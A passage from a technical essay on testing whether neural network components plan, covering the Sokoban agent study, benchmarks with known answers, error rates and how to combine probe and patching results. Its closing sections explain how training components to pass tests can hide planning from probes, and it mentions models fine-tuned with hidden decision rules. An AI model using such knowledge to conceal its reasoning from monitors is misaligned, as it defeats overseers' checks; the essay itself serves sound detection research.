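An invented example shows how the last step turns a small lead into a decision. Suppose that each tick multiplies a direction's activation by 1.2 and subtracts 0.3 times the competing direction's activation. If "down" starts at 0.60 and "right" at 0.50, their activations after four ticks are 0.61 and 0.11.

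The researchers tested steps 3 and 4 by intervening in the network. When they made the negative activations at a wall positive, the network drew a route straight through the wall. When they removed the connections between two competing directions, both routes stayed active. On large boards, routes faded before they reached their targets, and the agent could not solve a zigzag level bigger than 15 by 15 squares. The researchers used their account of the mechanism to fix this by multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2, after which the agent could solve zigzags of up to 25 by 25. They would have been unlikely to find such a specific repair if their account were false.

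The team trained four more networks from different random starting points and found similar path channels and kernels in them. In the main network, the mutual suppression between directions had appeared by 19 million training steps, less than 1 percent of the total.

### Whether this is a mesa-optimizer

The kernels contain part of a *transition model*, a model of how each action changes the board. An agent that optimizes also needs to rank its options, and Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the path activations do this. Targets raise the activations, obstacles lower them, and the network selects the route with the strongest ones. In this way they resemble a value function, which estimates how much reward each choice will bring.

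The resemblance to a value function is incomplete because the activations do not represent a route's length. Every step reduced the agent's reward in training, so a value function would give a longer route a lower score. The agent normally takes the shorter route because the kernels extend all routes at about the same speed and the shorter one connects first. To show this, the researchers wrote two unfinished routes into the agent's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each lacking its last two squares. The agent took the longer one. When the longer route lacked three squares and the shorter one lacked two, it took the shorter one.

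The team's judgement has changed. In an early talk, *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, Garriga-Alonso predicted that the network would contain candidate plans with evaluations attached. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for those evaluations and did not find them. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not search in the sense of generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest predicted value. The 2025 study presents the agent as proof that mesa-optimizers that act in an environment exist. In the slides for a later talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call the agent a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer and say that it has "sort of a value function".

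New evidence about the mechanism explains part of this change, but the standard also became looser. The 2024 study required the agent to have a value for each plan, while the later work treats competition between directions on individual squares as sufficient. The agent meets the looser standard for a mesa-optimizer because it extends and discards candidate routes until one connects a box to a target. Whether it meets the stricter standard remains open.

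### What a sceptic can still say

The table applies the five claims to the combined evidence.

| Claim | Best evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | Probes far ahead of the raw board | Very little |
| Used | Written-in plans change the route, and erasing path channels causes failures | Some random vectors also worked, and effects were smaller on hard levels |
| Computed here | The agent receives only the board, and its kernels build the routes | Very little |
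| Alternatives compared | Competing routes suppress each other, and blocked ones fade | No one has found a value for a whole plan |
| New goals and situations | The agent copes with new walls, extra boxes and some larger boards | The goal was always to put boxes on targets |

A sceptic's best argument is that the agent doesn't really compare alternatives. Each kernel only spreads activations to neighbouring squares, and the winning route is the one that connects first or most strongly, with no forecast of the total reward. On this view, the agent just has a clever rule for drawing paths. But ordinary search programs also consist of simple local steps, and spreading outward from a start until reaching a goal is a standard way to find a path. The agent satisfies Bush and colleagues' definition of planning if discarding routes that cannot work counts as evaluating their consequences. That seems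 reasonable in Sokoban, where most mistakes come from choosing such routes.

The researchers also could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels or explain how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another. Moving an obstacle or the player slightly sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason. In one simple level, the agent tried indefinitely to put two boxes on the same target.

### Why the case was favourable

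The network's activations have the same layout as the board, so Bush and colleagues knew where to look for information about each square. They acknowledge that they relied on this, and on a linear probe being able to read the plan. They obtained similar results for two other DRC agents and for a network without recurrence, but all of these also kept separate activations for each square. In a language model, a tester would have to search whole layers, using probes with many more parameters.

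The right concepts were also easy to guess, because a plan in Sokoban consists of pushes in four directions. Even so, one plausible set of labels failed. The right concepts would be harder to guess in a predictor that answers questions about software or politics.

The agent's reward depended only on the game, so training did not reward it for making its plans harder to read. If engineers instead trained a component until a probe no longer found a plan, they might select for plans that the probe cannot read.

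Finally, planning helps an agent win at Sokoban, so even before any tests it was likely that a strong player would do some planning. The prior probability of planning would be lower for a component that engineers trained only to predict.

The agent is still useful for checking other tests, because it is known to plan. Taufeeque and colleagues have released their networks, so a tester can try a new probe or intervention on them before using it on an unfamiliar component. A method that finds no plan in this agent is unlikely to find one in a harder case.

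## Error rates, and how to combine results into a verdict

No study published by December 2026 appears to give false positive or false negative rates for detecting planning in a component. Researchers have counted how often their tests come out positive, but they had no independent way of knowing which networks planned. A tester who wants error rates must measure them on *known cases*, which are networks already shown by some other method to plan or not to plan. The tester can then combine those rates with a prior to calculate the probability that a component plans.

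### Why published counts are not error rates

Nainani and colleagues' procedure is the closest thing to a general planning detector. But nobody knows the correct labels for the 60 programming exercises, and the published figures cover only solved, unambiguous cases. Nainani and colleagues expect the steps that narrow their search to keep almost all genuine planning positions, but measuring the false-negative rate would require a model whose planning positions are known.

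Counting internal features doesn't give an error rate either. Hanna and Ameisen found planning features for choosing between "a" and "an" and between "is" and "are", even in models that did these tasks badly. Those features might be false positives, or signs of an ability that is still too weak to affect the output.

Stricter tests also make mistakes, so treating their results as the truth can give misleading error rates for other tests. This could happen if probes were judged against patching, as they could be with the rhyming couplets. Suppose 20 of 100 components plan, and a perfect probe flags exactly those 20. Patching flags 14 of the planners and 4 of the other components. Judged against patching, the probe appears to miss 4 of the 18 components that patching flagged (22 percent) and to raise false alarms on 6 of the 82 that patching did not flag (7 percent), even though both of its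 true error rates are zero.

Results from several sites in one network also provide less evidence than the same number of independent results, because the sites share parameters and inputs. A standard correction divides the total number of results by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of sites per network and ρ is the correlation between results from the same network. With 20 sites in each of 10 networks and ρ = 0.5, the 200 results are equivalent to about 19 independent ones.

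Choosing the sites by their results introduces a further bias. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) searched the 5,120 neurons in one layer of Qwen 3.5 27B for those that predicted two measures of difficulty. For one measure, the 50 best neurons had a squared error of 0.79, compared with 1.98 for the whole layer. That analysis did not document that the test data was kept out of the selection. When the researchers repeated the selection using only the training data, the whole layer predicted both measures better than the selected neurons did.

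### Building networks with known answers

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists two ways to get a network whose computation is known: compiling a program into its parameters, or forcing it to follow a given computation during training.

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns short programs into transformers. One program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". In the compiled network, a feed-forward layer marks each "x" with 1 and every other token with 0, and an attention layer averages the marks. For "xacx", the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

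A tester could write two small maze programs to check a test for planning. One would add up the rewards along both corridors and choose the larger sum, while the other would look up the turn from the pattern of walls. Even if both made the same turns in ordinary mazes, a good test should flag the first and pass the second.

Compiled networks are unrealistic because most of their parameters are zero and each variable has its own directions in the activations, so a probe may do better on them than on a trained network. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) therefore trained new transformers to perform the same computations as compiled ones. It assigned each step of the program to a part of the new network, swapped activations there, and trained the network to respond as the compiled one did to the corresponding swap. It also swapped activations in parts with no assigned step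 and penalized any change in the output.

The collection contains 86 networks, 85 of them based on compiled programs. The programs perform sequence tasks such as counting or sorting tokens, so the collection can test whether a method finds a known computation but not whether it detects planning.

Known cases also need checking. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) applied the same training to 30 more programs. One program did not compile in time, and 21 of the trained networks failed to reproduce their programs' behaviour on new inputs, which left eight usable networks.

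### Networks trained with and without a reason to prepare

Training can also create matched known cases. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, gave small transformers a task that rewards preparation. At each position the network receives a random number *x* and a switch. The answer is *x* if the switch is off, and the sum of sin(10*x*) over the previous ten numbers if it is on. A two-layer network can hardly compute ten sines at once, so it does best to compute each one when the number arrives and store it for later.

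Ordinary training produced networks that did this. The researchers also used *myopic* training, which prevents an error at one position from changing how the network computes activations at earlier positions, so it does not reward storing a sine before it is used. With the switch on 30 percent of the time, the error was 0.0030 after ordinary training and 1.03 after myopic training, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero.

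The ordinary networks are known to prepare for later outputs, which the myopic ones are not trained to do. Preparation is much weaker than planning, since storing a sine doesn't require comparing alternatives. But the myopic networks are useful for measuring a probe's false positives, because a feature that helps with the present output may also reveal a later one. Wu and colleagues found that this overlap accounts for most of the apparent preparation in small language models such as GPT-2, and that preparation beyond this overlap became noticeable in a model with 2.8 billion parameters.

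The best known positives for planning itself are the Sokoban agents. Taufeeque and colleagues automatically labelled the planning channels in their four additional networks by measuring how well each channel predicted future movements at different offsets on the board. With the original network, that gives five candidates, but all share one design and one game. Even if they counted as independent, flagging all five would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that a test detects more than about 55 percent of such planners.

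Known negatives should resemble the component under test. For the maze network, the copy trained on a player who moves at random is a good choice, although the tester can only infer from its training that it does not plan.

### Untrained networks

A network with random parameters is a more certain negative, and a tester can make as many as needed. Suppose the tester runs the same analysis on *B* untrained copies, and *k* of them score at least as high as the trained network. The probability of such a high score under random computation is then estimated as

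*p* = (1 + *k*)/(*B* + 1).

If 3 of 100 copies match the maze network's score, *p* is 4/101, or about 4 percent. With 20 copies, the smallest possible *p* is 1/21, just under 5 percent.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applied this test to probes that read the sentiment of film reviews from the language model BERT. The probes beat random guessing at every layer, but the test did not distinguish the trained model from 100 randomly reinitialized copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed only at the middle layers. The words themselves carry much of this information, and it survives passing through random layers.

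Untrained networks are too easy as negatives, however, because they contain no learned model of walls and routes. Such a model might cause a probe to give a false positive on a good predictor. A test could therefore have a false positive rate of 1 percent on untrained networks and 30 percent on trained predictors that do not plan.

### Known cases that distort the rates

Fine-tuning a language model to have a hidden behaviour is another way to make a known positive, but the training method affects how easily a test finds the behaviour. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow hidden decision rules, such as when to buy a car. That training had reduced the quality of the models' conversation to 86 percent of the original model's. Wang and colleagues retrained the models on the same rules with a method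 that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, which largely avoided the damage. The logit lens became better at recovering the rules in the models whose general abilities improved most.

In a second collection of 19 models, the logit lens also worked better on models with more general knowledge left, with a rank correlation of 0.76. A damaged known case can therefore make a test look less sensitive than it is. The opposite can happen too, because some of the training methods left obvious traces of the behaviour in the activations. Wang and colleagues recommend averaging the fine-tuned parameters with the original ones,

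*W* = (1 − *q*)*W*<sub>original</sub> + *q* *W*<sub>tuned</sub>,

and choosing *q* so that the behaviour remains while the damage shrinks. For a tester, the safest course is to make known cases by several methods and report the rates for each.

The known cases should also have different correct answers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a method for finding which authority a model tries to please. The researchers first trained separate models to please different authorities, because a method that always picked the same authority could have looked accurate on a single model. Similarly, a planning test that flags every network has perfect sensitivity, and its false positives show up only when it is run on networks known not to plan.

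### What benchmarks with known answers have found

The most informative published results are about circuit discovery, the search for the connections responsible for a known computation. Tan and colleagues tested several methods on 16 networks, 15 of them from InterpBench. The table shows medians. For precision and recall, each method could select no more connections than the true circuit contains.

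| Method | How it scores connections | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Removes them one by one and checks the output | 0.979 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| EAP-IG | Estimates the effect of each swap from gradients averaged along a path | 0.975 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| EAP | Estimates the effect of each swap from a single gradient | 0.960 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Subnetwork probing, by connection | Trains a mask that preserves the behaviour | 0.855 | 0.50 | 0.47 |

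ACDC found little more than half of the true connections despite an AUROC near 0.98, because the median circuit contains only 5.7 percent of all connections. Suppose a network has 260 connections, 15 of them in the circuit, and a method flags 90 percent of those 15 and 10 percent of the rest. It flags about 14 true connections and 25 false ones, so its precision is about 35 percent. Planning may be as rare among components as true connections are here, in which case a tester should expect many false alarms even from a test with an excellent AUROC.

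The ranking of methods depended on how the researchers computed the AUROC. When they used ten fixed circuit sizes, an adapted method called PGExplainer had a median AUROC of 0.950. When they used every threshold, its median was 0.887 and ACDC ranked first.

The benchmark also shows that testing whether the selected connections preserve a network's behaviour is a poor substitute for checking them against a known answer. On a score where 1 means that the selected connections behave like the whole network, subnetwork probing reached 0.95 and EAP 0.83. But they ranked the true connections almost equally well, with average precisions of 0.51 and 0.49. One possible reason is that networks can contain backups. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows that if either of two neurons is enough to produce the output, an explanation that mentions only one of them still preserves the behaviour perfectly.

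These errors are about where a computation happens in small networks built for the purpose, so they can't be used as error rates for detecting planning. They do suggest that a tester should be more skeptical of claims about a plan's exact location than of claims that a plan exists.

Other benchmarks also contain known cases. *MIB* (2025) includes one transformer trained to implement a known circuit for completing sentences with the right name, so researchers can compute precision and recall. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) adds descriptions of what 163 components do in 84 InterpBench circuits. A tester could use these descriptions to check whether a method identifies what a component does as well as where it is.

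### How many known cases are enough

If a test raises no false alarms on *n* independent known negatives, the highest false positive rate compatible with that result at 95 percent confidence is

1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

If a test raises no false alarms on 30 negatives, the one-sided 95 percent upper bound on its false positive rate is 9.5 percent. Lowering that bound below 5 percent takes 59 negatives without a false alarm, and lowering it below 1 percent takes 299. Sensitivity, the share of planners that a test flags, is just as hard to measure. A test that flags 27 of 30 known planners has an estimated sensitivity of 90 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 73 to 98 percent.

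Near-duplicates make these figures too optimistic. Tan and colleagues excluded 48 InterpBench networks because they had the same circuits as 8 others. If a tester used all 56 as negatives and saw no false alarms, the formula would give a limit of 5.2 percent, compared with 31 percent for eight independent cases. The right figure lies between these, because networks with the same circuit can differ in their parameters.

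The tester also has to choose a threshold for each test, and Barez and colleagues warn that such thresholds may have little theoretical basis and need calibration. The tester can use half of the known cases to set the threshold and the other half to measure the error rates. Using the same cases for both would make the test look more accurate than it is.

### Testing many sites

A component offers many places to look for a plan, and each gives the test another chance to be wrong. For *m* independent tests with a false positive rate α, *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) gives the probability of at least one false alarm as

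1 − (1 − α)<sup>*m*</sup>.

If 20 sites are each tested at a false positive rate of 5 percent and their results are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 64 percent. If the results were always identical, the chance would be 5 percent, and real sites usually fall somewhere between. Testing each site at 0.05/20 = 0.25 percent keeps that chance at or below 5 percent however the sites are related, but it makes a real plan easier to miss.

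A less strict approach limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false alarms among the sites a test flags. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) applies this approach to features in language models and suggests researchers could report that at most 10 percent of their 129 discoveries are false. But the method limits the average share over many repetitions, so the share among these 129 could be higher. Limiting the false discovery rate is suitable for choosing which sites to examine further. If a single flagged site is enough to declare that a component plans, the tester needs to limit the chance of even one false alarm.

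Testers often use early results to decide where to test next or whether to continue. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) points out that estimates designed for a fixed sample can then mislead, and proposes uncertainty intervals that remain valid however often the tester checks them. A simpler solution is to explore freely on one set of mazes, then run a single fixed test on another.

### From error rates to a probability

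The error rates below are invented. Suppose 5 percent of the components of some type do planning. A probe has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 30 percent, and the corresponding rates for a patching test are 70 and 5 percent. The table shows results for 20,000 such components, assuming for now that the two tests err independently.

| Result | Components that plan | Components that do not | Share that plan |
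|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 1,000 | 19,000 | 5% |
| Probe positive | 900 | 5,700 | 14% |
| Both positive | 630 | 285 | 69% |
| Probe positive, patching negative | 270 | 5,415 | 4.7% |
| Both negative | 30 | 12,635 | 0.2% |

The same calculation is quicker with odds. A prior of 5 percent means odds of 1 to 19. Each result multiplies the odds by the probability of that result in a component that plans, divided by its probability in one that does not:

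1/19 · 0.90/0.30 · 0.70/0.05 = 42/19 ≈ 2.2, or 69 percent.

A positive probe result multiplies the odds by 3 and a positive patching result multiplies them by 14, so a low false positive rate can matter more than high sensitivity. If the probe is positive and patching is negative, the two results almost cancel out and the probability returns to about 5 percent.

Uncertainty in the error rates makes the final figure uncertain too. If the tester tried patching on only 30 negatives and saw no false positives, the true false positive rate could be close to 10 percent instead of 5. Two positive results would then give a final figure of 53 percent instead of 69.

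### Tests that make the same mistakes

Errors in probing and patching are not independent. If the maze network has memorized that players go left at a certain pattern of walls, a probe can read the turn from the network's activations and patching can show that the network uses it, so both tests can mistake a memorized habit for planning. The tests can also miss real planning. A network that plans only in mazes larger than any the tester tried will show no planning on any test.

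In the extreme case, the probe wrongly flags every component that patching wrongly flags, and patching misses every planner that the probe misses. With the same individual error rates, 700 planners and 950 other components would then test positive twice, so 42 percent of the double positives would be planners, instead of 69 percent. A positive probe would add no information to a positive patching result, and a negative patching result would add none to a negative probe. The table compares this case with independent mistakes for several priors.

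| Prior | Both positive, independent mistakes | Both positive, shared mistakes | Both negative, independent mistakes | Both negative, shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | 12% | 0.05% | 0.14% |
| 5% | 69% | 42% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| 30% | 95% | 86% | 1.9% | 5.8% |
| 60% | 98% | 95% | 6.3% | 18% |

Adding more tests does not help if they all miss the same planners. Suppose one planner in ten plans only in conditions that the tester never creates. Even if the tests always detect the other nine, a component that tests negative on all of them still has about a 0.5 percent chance of being a planner if the prior was 5 percent, and a 13 percent chance if the prior was 60 percent. Reducing that chance further requires testing in new conditions, such as larger mazes.

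The best way to deal with shared mistakes is to run all the tests on the same known cases and count how often the whole pattern of results occurs. This requires many known cases. If two tests jointly flag 63 percent of known planners and none of 30 known negatives, the joint false positive rate could still be as high as 9.5 percent, so the data support multiplying the odds by about 6.6, not by 42. With a prior of 5 percent, the cautious estimate of the updated probability is 26 percent.

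### Patterns of results and what to do next

The verdicts in the table assume that the tests included the usual controls.

| Pattern | Verdict | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| A probe reads the turn, but swapping it changes nothing | The turn is readable and no use has been shown | Swap all suspected copies at once, and probe a copy trained on a player who moves at random |
| Swaps change the output, but the turn disappears when the planner's messages are random | The component uses a plan that another part computed | Check that the random messages have not disrupted the component's ordinary predictions |
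| The component stitches well, but so does clustered noise | The stitching result is uninformative | Freeze the stitch and use it with new exits |
| The component computes and uses the turn, but fails when the exit moves | Look-ahead or a habit, which is a leak only if the design excludes it | Check that the component receives the exit's position and that a known planner passes |
| The component copes with moved exits but not with closed corridors | Stored predictions are more likely than a search | Close corridors at different distances from the junction |
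| It copes with both, and changing the value of one route inside it changes the choice | Planning is likely | Find out whose actions it ranks and what the ranking influences |
| All tests are negative, and they flag known planners | Planning is unlikely under the tested conditions | Try larger mazes, a nonlinear probe and relearning speed |
| All tests are negative, and they also miss known planners | No verdict | Repair the tests |

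Whether to discard a component depends on how bad each mistake would be, as well as on the probability that the component plans. If relying on a component that plans would be *c* times as bad as discarding a sound one, it makes sense to discard the component when that probability exceeds 1/(1 + *c*). With *c* = 50, the threshold is about 2 percent. A result of "both negative" would then justify keeping a component with a prior of 5 percent, but not one with a prior of 60 percent.

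### Components that engineers trained or selected to pass

Error rates measured on ordinary networks no longer hold once engineers use the test to change the component. Suppose 300 of 1,000 predictors plan, and patching has the same error rates as before. It flags 210 of the planners and 35 of the others. Of the 755 that pass, 90 (12 percent) plan.

Now suppose the engineers train the 245 flagged predictors further until they pass. If this removes planning from half of the 210 planners and hides it in the other half, 195 of the 1,000 predictors (19.5 percent) still plan. All of them pass, so the test's sensitivity has fallen from 70 percent to zero. If the training instead hides the planning in all 210, the share of planners stays at 30 percent, and passing the test is no evidence that a predictor doesn't plan.

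The training behind InterpBench gives some evidence that a test can miss computation in this way. An earlier version of the method trained networks to respond correctly to swaps, but only to swaps in the parts that had been assigned a step. Gupta and colleagues found that these networks could respond correctly while other parts still affected the output. Training the networks so that swaps in those other parts left the output unchanged largely corrected this, but only for inputs like those in training. Similarly, a predictor trained until nobody can find a plan in layer 5 might still have one in layer 6, or might use a plan only on unfamiliar inputs.

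Discarding a flagged predictor and training a new one from different random parameters is less harmful. If the runs are independent and the test doesn't influence training, the first version to pass has the same 12 percent probability of planning as any other that passes. With these rates, though, the test should flag only about a quarter of the runs. If it flags the first nine and passes the tenth, the training probably produces planners much more often than the prior assumed, and the tester should raise the estimated probability that the tenth plans.

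The risk is greater when engineers copy and modify the versions that come closest to passing, because each round then favours whatever makes planning harder to detect. Tuning the data or the training settings to improve test results can have the same effect more slowly.

Engineers can protect part of the evidence by keeping some tests secret from the people and programs that train the component, and using them only once, at the end. A reserved test should work on a different principle from the others. If engineers have already used a linear probe to select the component, another linear probe is likely to share its weaknesses, but a test of relearning speed may not.

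To get an error rate that applies to the component, the tester has to put known cases through the same treatment. For example, the tester could train 30 known planners until they pass the probe, confirm that they still find new routes when the exits and walls change, and then count how many the reserved test flags. If it flags 6 of the 30, its sensitivity for such components is about 20 percent, even if it was 90 percent before the training.
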